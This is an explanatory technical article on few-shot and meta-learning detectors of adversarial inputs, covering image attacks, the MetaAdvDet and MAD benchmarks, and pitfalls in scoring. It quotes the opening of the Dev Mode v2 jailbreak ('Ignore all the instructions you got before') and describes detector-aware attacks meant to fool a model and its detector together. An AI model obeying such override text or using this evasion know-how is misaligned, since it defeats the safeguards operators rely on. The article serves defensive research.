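# Few-shot and meta-learning detection of adversarial inputs: how it works and whether it transfers to new attacks

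## The detection problem and the vocabulary of few-shot learning

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered or composed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. A detector is a separate classifier that labels each input clean or adversarial before the model acts on it. Most detectors learn from large collections of known attacks and tend to do worse on attacks unlike the ones they trained on. Since 2019, some researchers have tried to fix this weakness with few-shot learning, which means learning a new class from a handful of examples. They combine it with meta-learning, in which a model trains on many small learning problems so that it adapts faster to the next one.

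In the best-known adversarial example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture. The noise changed each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. If the model multiplies its inputs by weights of average size m, and the attacker shifts each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

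For a language model, the adversarial input is usually a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one called Dev Mode v2, the most popular entry on the website JailbreakChat on 9 June 2023. It begins "Ignore all the instructions you got before", tells ChatGPT to act as a version of itself with a "Developer Mode" switched on, and ends with an empty slot. The reusable text is the exploit, and the harmful request pasted into the slot is the payload. A person wrote this exploit and anyone could copy it, unlike the noise added to the panda image, which is computed from the model's internals.

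### Making the model robust, or detecting the attack

One defence is to make the model robust, so that it still outputs "panda". The usual method is adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled attacked images to the training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a network that classifies handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence on those it still misclassified was 81.4%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Enhancing Generalization in Few-Shot Learning for Detecting Unknown Adversarial Examples* that added robustness can lower accuracy on ordinary images, and that training against one type of perturbation may leave the model open to another.

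Detection is a smaller task because the detector only has to recognize that someone has tampered with the picture, not that the animal is a panda. The system can then reject the input or pass it to a person. Detection also requires no changes to the protected model. Piet and colleagues emphasize this advantage for language models: retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags the latest jailbreaks by months, whereas the operator can retrain a small separate classifier far more often.

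An attacker who can fool the model may also be able to fool the detector. Researchers therefore distinguish an oblivious attacker, who doesn't know about any detector and attacks only the model, from a detector-aware attacker (many papers say "adaptive"), who tries to fool both at once. A detection rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of attacker produced the test inputs. For images, a detector-aware attack is easy to set up. The attacker searches for a perturbation that increases a weighted sum of the classifier's error and the detector's error.

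### Types of image attack

Researchers usually constrain an image attack by capping the distance between the original and altered images. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, and a cap on it allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest barely change.

A single-step gradient attack computes, once, how the classifier's loss (its error on the correct label) responds to each pixel, and then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

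x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's weights and L the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the gibbon example. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest change that works. Iterative gradient attacks, such as the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent (PGD), take many smaller steps and pull the image back within the permitted distance after each one.

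Minimal-perturbation attacks, such as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner (C&W), look for the smallest change that flips the label. DeepFool treats the classifier's boundaries as locally flat and moves the image towards the nearest one, repeating until the label changes. Spatial attacks move pixels by rotating, shifting or slightly warping the image. Semantic attacks change colour or texture but leave the content recognisable to a person, and the changes can be large and plainly visible. In the 2019 benchmark that much of this research uses, the attack labelled "semantic" simply turns the image into its photographic negative.

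Attacks that work in a similar way and leave similar traces form an attack family. FGSM and its iterative descendants are one.

### What an ordinary detector needs

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) built an ordinary supervised detector. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and froze its weights. They then used one attack to make an adversarial copy of each of 45,000 training images. On these 90,000 images, originals and copies together, they trained a small network that branches off from one of the classifier's inner layers and outputs the probability that an input is adversarial. Although people cannot see the perturbations, the detector labelled more than 80% of test images correctly against every attack strong enough to push the classifier below 30% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

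How well such a detector transfers to other attacks depends on how similar the attacks are. Metzen and colleagues trained one detector on the single-step attack, using a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It was 89% accurate on that attack and 61% accurate on the L2 version of DeepFool. Detectors trained on DeepFool did well there on all the other attacks. But on CIFAR-10 the DeepFool detectors transferred poorly, so training on a stronger attack does not reliably cover weaker ones. Even within a single attack, detectors trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones.

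More recent detectors have narrowed the gap for closely related attacks. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes a detector that learned only from single-step examples and averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient attacks. On TIPIM, an attack less like the rest, a score that had averaged 99% fell to 84%. Ordinary supervised detectors can therefore catch some new attacks but fail on a sufficiently different one, and the defender does not choose which attack comes next. Jailbreak detection shows a similar decline over time. A detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month of prompts missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

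In response to this weakness, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019) argued in *MetaAdvDet* that detecting new attacks is a few-shot learning problem, and they believe they were the first to define it as one. Attackers keep inventing methods, such as the C&W attack, to get past current detectors. Most detectors need tens of thousands of examples to train, and collecting that many takes longer than inventing the next attack. Defenders therefore have only a few examples of a new attack when they most need a detector for it.

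This argument depends on attack examples being scarce. A defender who has the attack's code can generate as many examples as time allows. Ma and colleagues did this for their own experiments, producing more than 40,000 training images with most of their fifteen attacks taken from a public software library. Examples are scarce when the code is secret, which is the case they describe, or when each example takes substantial resources to make. Someone must also notice and label the first few examples. Liu and colleagues assume the defender can do this by hand or from the system's response.

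The condition holds more often for jailbreaks, since a defender may see a working prompt without knowing how its writer arrived at it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reaches much the same position by starting from the fact that attackers have publicly broken even strong defences for language models within hours of release. It proposes watching for new jailbreaks and blocking a whole class of them after observing a handful.

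### One episode

Researchers train and test few-shot detectors on episodes, which many papers call tasks. An episode is a small problem with a few labelled examples for the detector to learn from and further examples to test it on.

In few-shot learning, "way" is the number of classes and "shot" is the number of labelled examples per class. A two-way, one-shot episode for adversarial detection therefore has two classes, clean and adversarial, with one labelled example of each. The detector adapts to these two images, called the support set, which might be, for example, an untouched photograph and one warped by a spatial attack. It then labels a query set of 30 other images, 15 clean and 15 warped by the same attack, and is scored on the results. In a five-shot episode, the support set grows to ten images and the query set stays the same.

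During meta-training, the detector works through thousands of such episodes built from known attacks; Ma and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both use 20,000. Training compares the detector's predictions on the queries with their labels and adjusts its weights based on the errors. Over many episodes, the detector gets better at learning from a support set, not only at detecting any one attack. Meta-testing then uses episodes built from other attacks, with 1,000 episodes in both papers. At this stage the query labels are used only to score the predictions, and the reported result is the average over episodes.

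A held-out attack is one that researchers exclude from meta-training. At test time, the support set still contains one or five labelled examples of that attack, and the queries come from the same attack. Liu and colleagues call adversarial examples "unknown" in this sense. In zero-example detection, which is harder, the detector receives no examples of the attack in training or at test time. Success on held-out attacks with a support set is not evidence of success at zero-example detection.

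### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of queries that the detector labels correctly. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags as adversarial. Most detectors give each input a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold that the operator sets. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs.

AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, it includes thresholds that no operator would use. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) reports a detector with an AUC of about 0.72 against a detector-aware C&W attack on photographs of house numbers, but at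 a false positive rate of 1% it caught only 1.6% of the attacks.

Each episode is built so that half of its inputs are adversarial. The share of adversarial inputs in real traffic, called the base rate, may be far lower. If it is, false alarms are a much bigger problem than accuracy on an episode indicates.

The main image papers report F1, which needs more care. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for whichever class the researchers call positive:

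F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of inputs labelled positive that are positive, and recall is the share of actual positives that the detector labels positive. Ma and colleagues treat clean images as the positive class, although one would expect it to be adversarial images. Liu and colleagues do the same for F1 but treat adversarial images as positive for AUC. When clean images are the positive class, a missed attack lowers precision and a false alarm lowers recall.

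If a detector has learned nothing and calls all 30 queries clean, 15 of its labels are right, so its precision is 0.5 with clean as the positive class. Its recall is 1 because it passes every clean image. F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.667, although accuracy is 50% and the detector catches no attacks. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves more generally that a classifier with no information maximises its expected F1 by calling every input positive. If the positive class makes up a share b of the inputs, that score is 2b / (1 + b), which is 0.667 for b = 0.5 and would be 0.995 if 99 inputs in 100 were clean.

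| Detector's behaviour on 15 clean and 15 adversarial queries | Attacks caught | Accuracy | F1 (clean as positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything clean | 0 of 15 | 50% | 0.667 |
| Passes every clean image and catches two attacks | 2 of 15 | 57% | 0.698 |
| Is right on ten images of each class | 10 of 15 | 67% | 0.667 |
| Is right on half of each class, as in guessing | 7.5 of 15 on average | 50% | about 0.5 |

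An F1 of 0.70 on balanced queries may therefore come from a detector that misses nearly every attack. The risk is greatest where someone has tuned the threshold for F1. Ma and colleagues did this for NeuralFP, one of the rival methods in their comparison, by picking the best threshold separately for each episode. Its score could hardly fall below 0.667, whatever it had learned.

A detector that can tell clean inputs from adversarial ones can still have a lower F1 than one that gives the same answer every time. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, on ImageNet photographs with one example per class, a detector labelled 61.7% of the queries correctly and had an AUC of 0.708, but its F1 was only 0.572. By F1 alone, it looks worse than a detector that calls everything clean. When F1 is in this range, accuracy or AUC is needed to tell whether the detector has learned anything.

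## Building training episodes from known attacks

Researchers train few-shot detectors on published attacks, so how they choose those attacks and divide them into episodes determines how meaningful a good score on a "new" attack is. Ma and colleagues developed a procedure for images in 2019, and Liu and colleagues reused it with small changes in 2024.

### From attacked images to episodes

Building the episodes starts with a target classifier, the model under attack. Ma and colleagues used a small network with four convolutional layers and two deeper networks, ResNet-10 and ResNet-18. They used the CleverHans library to run their fifteen attacks against each target. The images came from CIFAR-10, MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing).

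Ma and colleagues kept only the altered images that fooled the target classifier. Liu and colleagues did the same, and also required that the target had labelled the original correctly. This filtering leaves some attacks with far more images than others. On MNIST, with the small network as target, the spatial attack gave Ma and colleagues 58,820 training images, while SPSA, which estimates the classifier's gradient from its outputs, gave 1,260. In Liu and colleagues' data, turning a CIFAR-10 photograph into its negative fooled the target 57% of the time, while DeepFool succeeded every time. Some attacks are also slow. EAD, a relative of C&W, took Liu and colleagues 89.5 hours on a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 13,400 images.

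The benchmark excludes failed attempts, so its scores measure only how well a detector catches successful attacks. An operator might also want to flag failed attempts as a sign that someone is probing the system.

A one-shot training episode contains 36 images from one randomly chosen attack and 36 clean images. One image of each class goes in the support set, and the other 35 of each are queries. The episode has 72 images, or 80 in the five-shot version. Test episodes are smaller, with 32 images for one-shot and 40 for five-shot. The next episode may use a different attack, so the detector has to handle changing attacks, as it would after deployment.

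Ma and colleagues processed their 20,000 episodes in batches of 30. The detector adapts to each of the 30 support sets separately, starting from the same weights each time. The errors on all 30 query sets then determine one correction to the starting weights. Four passes through the 20,000 episodes give about 2,700 corrections.

The episodes reuse images heavily. On CIFAR-10, 20,000 one-shot episodes draw 720,000 clean images from a training set of 50,000, so each photograph appears about 14 times per pass. The adversarial images are altered copies of the same photographs. On MNIST, if the nine training attacks come up equally often, each of the 1,260 SPSA images appears more than 60 times per pass.

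### The cross-adversary split

To test the detector on attacks it wasn't trained on, Ma and colleagues divided their fifteen attacks into nine for training, five for testing and one for validation, which is used to choose settings such as the number of passes. They call this the cross-adversary benchmark. Each attack belongs to only one group, and similar attacks go in the same group. For example, MI-FGSM is a modified version of FGSM, so the two stay together. The training attacks use the dataset's training images and the test attacks use its test images, so the photographs differ too.

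| Attack | Group | How it finds the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Training | Takes one step along the sign of the gradient |
| BIM, PGD, MI-FGSM | Training | Take many small gradient steps; MI-FGSM adds momentum |
| C&W | Training | Searches for the smallest L2 change that flips the label |
| JSMA | Training | Changes the pixels with the most influence on the output |
| SPSA | Training | Estimates the gradient from outputs on randomly perturbed copies |
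| VAT | Training | Moves in the direction that most changes the output probabilities |
| MaxConfidence | Training | Looks for the wrong label with the highest confidence |
| L-BFGS | Validation | Searches for a small L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label |
| EAD | Test | Adds a second distance penalty to the C&W search |
| DeepFool | Test | Steps towards the nearest class boundary |
| NewtonFool | Test | Lowers the correct label's probability in small steps |
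| Spatial Transformation | Test | Moves pixels instead of changing their values |
| Semantic | Test | Turns the image into its negative |

The split keeps the four attacks from the FGSM line together, but it breaks its own rule elsewhere. The clearest case is EAD, the elastic-net attack. Write δ for the change to an image x, and let f be a term that stays large while the classifier still gives the right label. The L2 version of C&W, which Ma and colleagues use, minimises

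‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

and EAD minimises

‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁ + c · f(x + δ)

The constant c sets the importance of fooling the classifier relative to keeping the change small. EAD's extra term is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, weighted by β, and it pushes many of those changes to zero. With β = 0, the C&W and EAD objectives are the same. The two attacks are at least as similar as FGSM and MI-FGSM, though EAD's perturbations are usually sparser than C&W's. C&W is in the training group and EAD is in the test group.

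DeepFool and NewtonFool are less closely related to C&W. They search differently and don't minimise the same objective, but they also try to cross the class boundary with a small change. Three of the five test attacks therefore resemble an attack in the training group. The validation attack, L-BFGS, is another minimal-perturbation method, so the settings were also chosen using an attack that resembles part of the test group. Only the spatial and semantic attacks belong to families absent from training.

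The evidence is mixed on whether test attacks are easier to detect when they have close relatives in training. Ma and colleagues report separate scores for three test attacks, and their detector did worst on NewtonFool, the only one of the three with a close relative in training. This is probably because NewtonFool's changes are faint, whereas a photographic negative is obvious once the detector has one example. An average over the five test attacks therefore mixes the effect of relatedness with how hard each attack is to detect. The spatial and semantic results are better evidence of whether a detector transfers to a new family.

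### Changing the images or the target

Ma and colleagues designed two further tests that keep the attacks the same but change the dataset or the target network. In the cross-domain test, the detector is trained on attacked images of digits and tested on attacked images of clothing, or the reverse. In the cross-architecture test, it is trained on images made to fool one target network and tested on images made to fool another. This test pairs ResNet-10 with ResNet-18 and with the small network, each in both directions, for a total of four pairings. The detector's own architecture doesn't change.

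Both tests use all attack types in training, so neither involves a new attack. Liu and colleagues argue that the results are therefore not directly relevant to detecting unknown adversarial examples. That seems right, but the tests are still useful. Adversarial images made against one network often fool another, so an attacker may well work on a different model from the one in service. A detector that has learned patterns specific to one target would fail against such an attack.

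A harder test would use a new attack family against a new target on unfamiliar images, since a real attacker can change all three at once. Ma and colleagues vary them in separate tests, and good results on each don't guarantee a good result on the combination.

### How many tasks are in 20,000 episodes

Meta-learning treats each episode as a sample from a population of possible tasks, in the hope that a detector trained on enough samples will work on new ones. However, the 20,000 training episodes aren't independent. If the nine training attacks come up equally often, each supplies about 2,200 episodes. Two PGD episodes contain different photographs but the same kind of trace, so the second adds little information about how attacks differ.

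Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, which arises when they interview many people in a few villages:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of episodes, m is the number of episodes per attack, and ρ is the share of the variation between episodes that comes from the attack rather than the choice of images. The true value of ρ is unknown. If it were 0.1, the 20,000 episodes would be equivalent to about 90 independent ones. If it were 0.5, they would be equivalent to 18, and if it were 1, only nine. Generating more episodes from the same nine attacks would not help much. With ρ at 0.1, 200,000 episodes would still be equivalent to about 90 independent ones.

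Even nine overstates the number of different training attacks, since four are from the FGSM family and counting them as one leaves six. An average over 1,000 test episodes has little random error as a measure of performance on the five test attacks, but five attacks, some of them similar, are a small sample for judging performance on attacks in general.

In *Adversarial Task Up-sampling for Meta-learning*, Wu, Huang and Wei study other uses of meta-learning and point out that its success on existing benchmarks depends on training tasks that cover the test tasks. When there are too few tasks, or they are too much alike, the learner memorises them or overfits. A detector that memorised its tasks would learn one fixed rule that separates clean images from all nine attacks, and would ignore the support set. The episodes allow this because Ma and colleagues give clean images the same label in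 every episode. Such a detector could do very well in training and still learn little from one example of a spatial attack.

Wu and colleagues respond by generating additional training tasks, but they say that how to make tasks both correct and sufficiently imaginative is an open question. For attacks, an easier option is to vary the target as well as the method. *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025), which concerns classifiers of radio signals, builds each training task from one attack method and one substitute model, a stand-in for the classifier under attack. Ma and colleagues could have done the same. They had attacked three architectures, so nine attacks would have given 27 combinations, but their cross-adversary results use only images made against the small network. Varying the strength of each attack, which caused problems for Metzen and colleagues' detectors, should help too.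 None of these variations creates a new attack family, though, because PGD run against three networks is still the same attack method.

### Whether image content can give the answer away

In a small episode, a detector may learn to distinguish categories of image instead of finding traces of tampering. Ma and colleagues state that the examples of one class in an episode come from one attack on one category of image, so the adversarial class might consist entirely of attacked frogs. If the clean images showed something else, the detector could separate the two classes by recognizing frogs. Ma and colleagues don't state whether the clean images in that episode are frogs too. The README they published with their code names the script that sorts the images into episodes but doesn't explain how the script chooses categories.

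If the attacked images are all frogs and the clean images are all trucks, the detector can ignore tampering. From a support set of one attacked frog and one clean truck, it can learn to separate frogs from trucks and label every query correctly. If the clean images come from all ten categories in equal numbers, calling every frog adversarial still gives 95% accuracy on average. The category carries no information only if the clean images are also all frogs.

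The risk would be greatest on MNIST, where two digits are easy to tell apart from one example each, and where Ma and colleagues report their best scores. Most of the rival methods in their comparison adapt to the same support sets, so they could use the same clue. But a detector trained on thousands of such episodes would have had far more practice at using it, and any advantage it shows might come from that practice instead of from detecting tampering. The problem may not exist, but the high MNIST scores need to be checked for it before anyone reads them as evidence of detecting tampering.

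If the adversarial images in an episode show frogs and the clean ones show something else, a detector may separate them by content instead of by traces of tampering. Replacing the attacked queries with their unaltered originals would test for this. A detector that relies on traces of tampering should label the originals clean, while one that relies on content will still label the frogs adversarial. Drawing both classes from the same category avoids the problem. It also removes a source of noise, since with one example per class the detector can't easily identify which difference between the two images matters.

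Liu and colleagues describe their episodes as random samples and don't mention any rule about image categories. With random sampling, an image's category doesn't systematically indicate whether it was attacked, but a single support set may still contain an attacked image of a frog and a clean image of a truck. The difference in content then misleads the detector, because the queries don't follow the same pattern.

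### The MAD benchmark

*MAD* (meta adversarial defense), a 2023 paper by Peng, Zhou and colleagues, uses a larger collection of attacks. Its episodes train the classifier itself to label attacked images correctly, without a separate detector. The researchers ran 30 attacks against a ResNet-18 on the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and kept the successful results. They excluded attacks that produced too few usable images, which left 22 for MNIST and 29 for CIFAR-10.

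The training method is called meta-adversarial training (Meta-AT). Each episode has a support set of clean images and images from five attacks. The training queries are more clean images and images from one of those five attacks. The classifier adapts to the support set, and training then updates the shared starting weights to reduce its errors on the queries. At test time, the classifier adapts to a few examples of the new attacks. The labels are image categories, so the classifier's task is to recognise what an image shows, such as a frog, and doing so is no longer a shortcut.

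The collection has more attacks than Ma and colleagues' but not proportionally more variety. On CIFAR-10, 12 of the 22 training attacks are versions of FGSM or PGD. On MNIST, two of the five "new" attacks are variants of training attacks. EOTPGD is a version of PGD, and the other is TIFGSM with a different resize rate.

The benchmark's results show what such relatives can do to an average. Its basic measure is the defence success rate:

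(accuracy after defence − accuracy under attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack)

Since the researchers kept only images that fooled the original model, its accuracy under attack is zero, and the measure reduces to accuracy after defence divided by the original clean accuracy. It can exceed 100% if the adapted model does better on attacked images than the original did on clean ones. To reward fast methods, the researchers then multiply by e^(−t), where t is the training time in hours. For Meta-AT, t is so small that the multiplier barely changes the result.

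| "New" attack on MNIST | Relation to the training attacks | Meta-AT score |
|---|---|---|
| TIFGSM, different resize rate | Same method in training | 101 |
| EOTPGD | Version of PGD | 101 |
| FAB | Minimal-perturbation attack, like C&W | 101 |
| GeoDA | Searches by querying the model, as some training attacks do | 61 |
| Spatial transformation | No close relative | 27 |

The average success rate on the new MNIST attacks is 79.6% before the time discount, but results vary widely by attack. The model handles three relatives of its training attacks almost perfectly and mostly fails on the spatial attack. This pattern doesn't hold on CIFAR-10, where EOTPGD scores only 69, even though PGD is again in training, while a more unusual attack based on the Wasserstein distance scores 96. As with NewtonFool, knowing an attack's relatives isn't enough to predict the result, so researchers need to report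 each attack separately.

Changing the classifier also has its usual cost: Meta-AT lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.8% to 88.6%.

### Attacks per episode, class balance and shots

Ma et al. and Liu et al. use one attack per episode. This suits the case they have in mind, a single new attack, but works less well if several attackers are active at once, which Liu et al. list as a limit of their method. Their detector represents each class by an average, and a mixture of warped images and faint noise may not have a useful average.

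*A Multi-directional Meta-Learning Framework for Class-Generalizable Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes training episodes built for the mixed attacks that network security researchers often face. The inner step uses only normal traffic. The outer step adds combinations of attack families, with 5 to 50 samples of each, while other families stay out of training. The model therefore learns from normal traffic first and uses the attacks to correct what it learned, whereas Ma and colleagues' detector is trained on both classes from the start.

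It is unclear how much the number of attacks matters. Peng, Zhou and colleagues compared two, three, four and five attacks per support set on MNIST and found little difference. They left out one attack per support set because they considered it too similar to ordinary adversarial training. The image detectors use only one, so the comparison doesn't show whether mixing attacks would help them.

Balancing clean and adversarial images in an episode is as much a matter of convenience as of principle. Ma and colleagues applied nine attacks to every photograph, which gave them about 404,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images for training and at most 50,000 clean ones. Drawing equal numbers for each episode stops the larger class from dominating. An episode can also contain more clean examples than adversarial ones, which is likelier in real traffic. In *Anomaly Detection in Human Language via Meta-Learning*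 (2025), which covers unusual texts, each support set has 50 normal texts and five anomalies. The larger support set made training more stable. Clean examples are easy to get, so a defender with only one attacked image has little reason to give the detector only one clean image. Liu and colleagues' labelling step, however, assumes that half the queries are adversarial.

Ma and colleagues' method requires the same number of shots in training and testing, so they train one detector for one-shot episodes and another for five-shot episodes. A defender whose collection grows from one example of a new attack to five would have to switch detectors or accept a mismatch. The number of training queries is less constrained because the query images come from attacks the defender can already generate. Using 35 per class instead of 15 gives a steadier error signal without requiring more examples of the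 new attack.

"One-shot" also means something different in MAD. In Meta-AT's "5-way, 1-shot" setting, the five ways are attacks, and one shot is one image per category for each attack. With ten categories, a test support set contains 50 attacked images, compared with one in Ma and colleagues' episodes.

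## Adapting a detector by gradient steps: MetaAdvDet

Besides episodes, the method needs a training procedure that rewards a detector for learning from a support set. Ma and colleagues took theirs from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), and called the resulting detector MetaAdvDet.

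### Starting weights that adapt quickly

MAML finds starting weights from which a few steps of gradient descent on a small support set give low error on the queries, whereas ordinary training fits one set of weights to all the training data. MAML adds no parameters to the network and works with any model trained by gradient descent.

Write θ for the starting weights, Sᵢ and Qᵢ for the support and query sets of episode i, and L for the loss. The inner update adapts the weights to one episode:

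θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇L(θ; Sᵢ)

The outer update corrects the starting weights:

θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σᵢ L(θ′ᵢ; Qᵢ)

The learning rates α and β set the size of each step. The outer update measures the loss at the adapted weights θ′ᵢ but changes the starting weights θ. Since θ′ᵢ depends on θ, the chain rule gives

∇_θ L(θ′ᵢ; Qᵢ) = (I − α ∇²L(θ; Sᵢ)) ∇L(θ′ᵢ; Qᵢ)

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives. The bracket measures how far the adapted weights move when the starting weights move a little. It takes an extra backward pass to compute, so many researchers use a first-order version of MAML that leaves the bracket out.

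Suppose the model has a single weight θ, and the loss is (θ − 1)² for one task and (θ − 3)² for the other. Each task uses the same loss for its support and query sets. θ starts at 0, the inner rate is 0.25 and the outer rate is 0.1.

| | Task with loss (θ − 1)² | Task with loss (θ − 3)² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at θ = 0 | −2 | −6 |
| Adapted value θ′ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Loss after adapting | 0.25 | 2.25 |
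| Gradient at θ′ | −1 | −3 |
| Bracket, 1 − 0.25 × 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full gradient for the start | −0.5 | −1.5 |

The full gradients add up to −2, so the outer update moves the start from 0 to 0.2. The first-order version ignores the derivative through the inner step, so its gradients are −1 and −3. They add up to −4 and move the start to 0.4. With repeated updates, both versions settle at θ = 2, halfway between the two targets.

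Ordinary training on the two losses together would also settle at 2, so MAML has no advantage here. It helps when some tasks are quicker to learn than others. If the second loss is 2(θ − 3)² instead, one inner step on it lands exactly on 3 from any starting point, so MAML can start at 1, where the first task is already solved. Each task's loss is then zero after one step on that task. Ordinary training ends at 7/3, and one step from there leaves a loss of 0.44 on the first task. For a detector, the equivalent would be starting weights that favour the attacks it can't learn from a few examples.

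Finn and colleagues demonstrated the difference on sine waves. Each task was to fit a wave with its own height and phase from a few points. A network trained with MAML could fit a new wave from five points, and even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it inferred the shape of the other half. A network trained on all the waves in the ordinary way, then adapted by gradient steps on the same points, failed because the same input had a different correct output on each training wave.

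Detection doesn't have that contradiction, because one fixed rule could in principle be right in every episode. We therefore can't predict the size of MAML's advantage on attacks from its advantage on sine waves.

MAML's advantage in recognising objects is closer to the case of detecting adversarial inputs, though there too the classes change from one episode to the next. Finn and colleagues tested it on MiniImagenet, a few-shot benchmark of photographs, using episodes with five unfamiliar classes, where guessing gives 20% accuracy. With one example per class, MAML reached 48.7%, against 28.9% for an ordinary network fine-tuned on the same examples. With five examples per class, the figures were 63.1% and 49.8%.

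The first-order version was about as accurate, at 48.1% with one example and 63.2% with five, and it cut computing time by about a third. Finn and colleagues suggest that the two versions perform similarly partly because networks of this type are almost linear over short distances, which makes the second derivatives small. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) also reports very similar accuracy for MAML, its first-order version and Reptile, a simpler method that moves the starting weights towards the adapted ones.

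### The MetaAdvDet algorithm

Ma and colleagues describe MetaAdvDet as a framework of two networks, as do Peng and colleagues in their MAD paper. The master network holds the starting weights θ, and the task network, which has the same architecture, holds the adapted weights θ′. The framework is essentially MAML with a name for each set of weights. What was new in 2019 was applying MAML to episodes built from attacks.

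One round of training works as follows:

1. Draw 30 episodes at random.
2. For each episode, copy the master network's weights into the task network, overwriting what the previous episode left there.
3. Train the task network on the support set for 12 gradient steps, at a learning rate of 0.001.
4. Run the adapted task network on the 70 queries and compute the gradient of its error.
5. Add up the gradients from all 30 episodes, multiply the sum by 0.0001 and subtract it from the master network's weights.

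Ma and colleagues made the outer learning rate ten times smaller than the inner one because it applies to the sum of the gradients from 30 episodes. This is equivalent to applying a rate of 0.003 to the average gradient, which is three times the inner rate.

The task network takes 960,000 inner steps in four passes through the 20,000 episodes, and it loses its adapted weights after every episode. Only the query gradients update the master network. The commands in the README for Ma and colleagues' code run three passes instead of four, which gives the master network 2,000 corrections.

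The published algorithm uses the full MAML gradient, differentiating the query error with respect to the weights the task network had before its inner steps. Ma and colleagues write that the summed gradients can update the master network because the two networks share a structure and parameters, but this would justify the first-order version equally well. The README doesn't specify which gradient the code computes.

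The choice probably matters little. With 12 inner steps, the full gradient contains a product of 12 bracketed terms, but the small inner learning rate keeps each term close to the identity. In a direction where the second derivative is 10, each step contributes a factor of 0.99, and the product of all 12 is 0.89. The second derivative would have to be about 100 for the product to fall to 0.28.

The query images come from the same attack as the support set, so the outer update trains the detector to generalise from one or five images of an attack to other images of that attack. Ma and colleagues call the query set a surrogate for new attacks, but only the test episodes can show whether this ability carries over to new attacks.

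At test time, the task network again starts as a copy of the master. It takes 20 gradient steps on the support set, labels the 30 queries, and resets to the master's weights before the next episode, so nothing it learns about one test attack helps with another. Taking more steps than in training should do no harm, because Finn and colleagues trained their sine-wave network to adapt in a single step and found that it kept improving with more.

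### A small network and very small batches

The detector has three blocks. Each contains a convolutional layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, batch normalisation, a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) and 2 × 2 max pooling. A final layer outputs the probabilities that the image is clean or adversarial. For CIFAR-10 images, the detector has about 76,000 weights.

Fitting 76,000 weights to two images could easily cause overfitting, but the small learning rate limits this risk because the weights can't move far. In the one-weight example, 12 steps at a rate of 0.001 would move the weight only 2.4% of the way to either target. A network can change its outputs with much smaller movements in each weight because thousands of weights shift together. Finn and colleagues describe MAML as searching for weights where the loss on new tasks is especially sensitive to such movements.

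Batch normalisation also influences the scores, though less obviously. It rescales each filter's output by the mean and variance over the current batch of images, and it keeps running averages of these statistics for later use. Ma and colleagues set the layer's momentum to 1, which in PyTorch, the software they used, makes the layer keep only the latest batch's statistics. The statistics used to label the queries might therefore come from the two support images, or from the 30 queries themselves if the layer is still in training mode. Ma and colleagues don't specify which.

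In the second case, called transductive inference, each query's predicted label depends partly on the other 29 queries. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, sharing batch statistics across the test images raised Reptile's accuracy on MiniImagenet from 47.1% to 50.0% with one example per class, and from 62.7% to 66.0% with five. A detector that gained accuracy this way would be relying on a batch that is half adversarial, whereas in deployment it might receive one image at a time, or thousands of clean images for each attacked one.

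### How shots and steps affect the result

Ma and colleagues varied the number of shots and the number of fine-tuning steps on CIFAR-10, with the test attacks held out of training. Their baseline, which they call DNN, is the same three-block network trained in the ordinary way on all the images from the training attacks, then given the same fine-tuning steps on each support set. A second version, DNN (balanced), was trained on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

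MetaAdvDet scored well above both across the range of shots. Its F1 after one fine-tuning step was higher than the DNN's after any number of steps. Its score levelled off at around 20 steps, which is why they chose that number.

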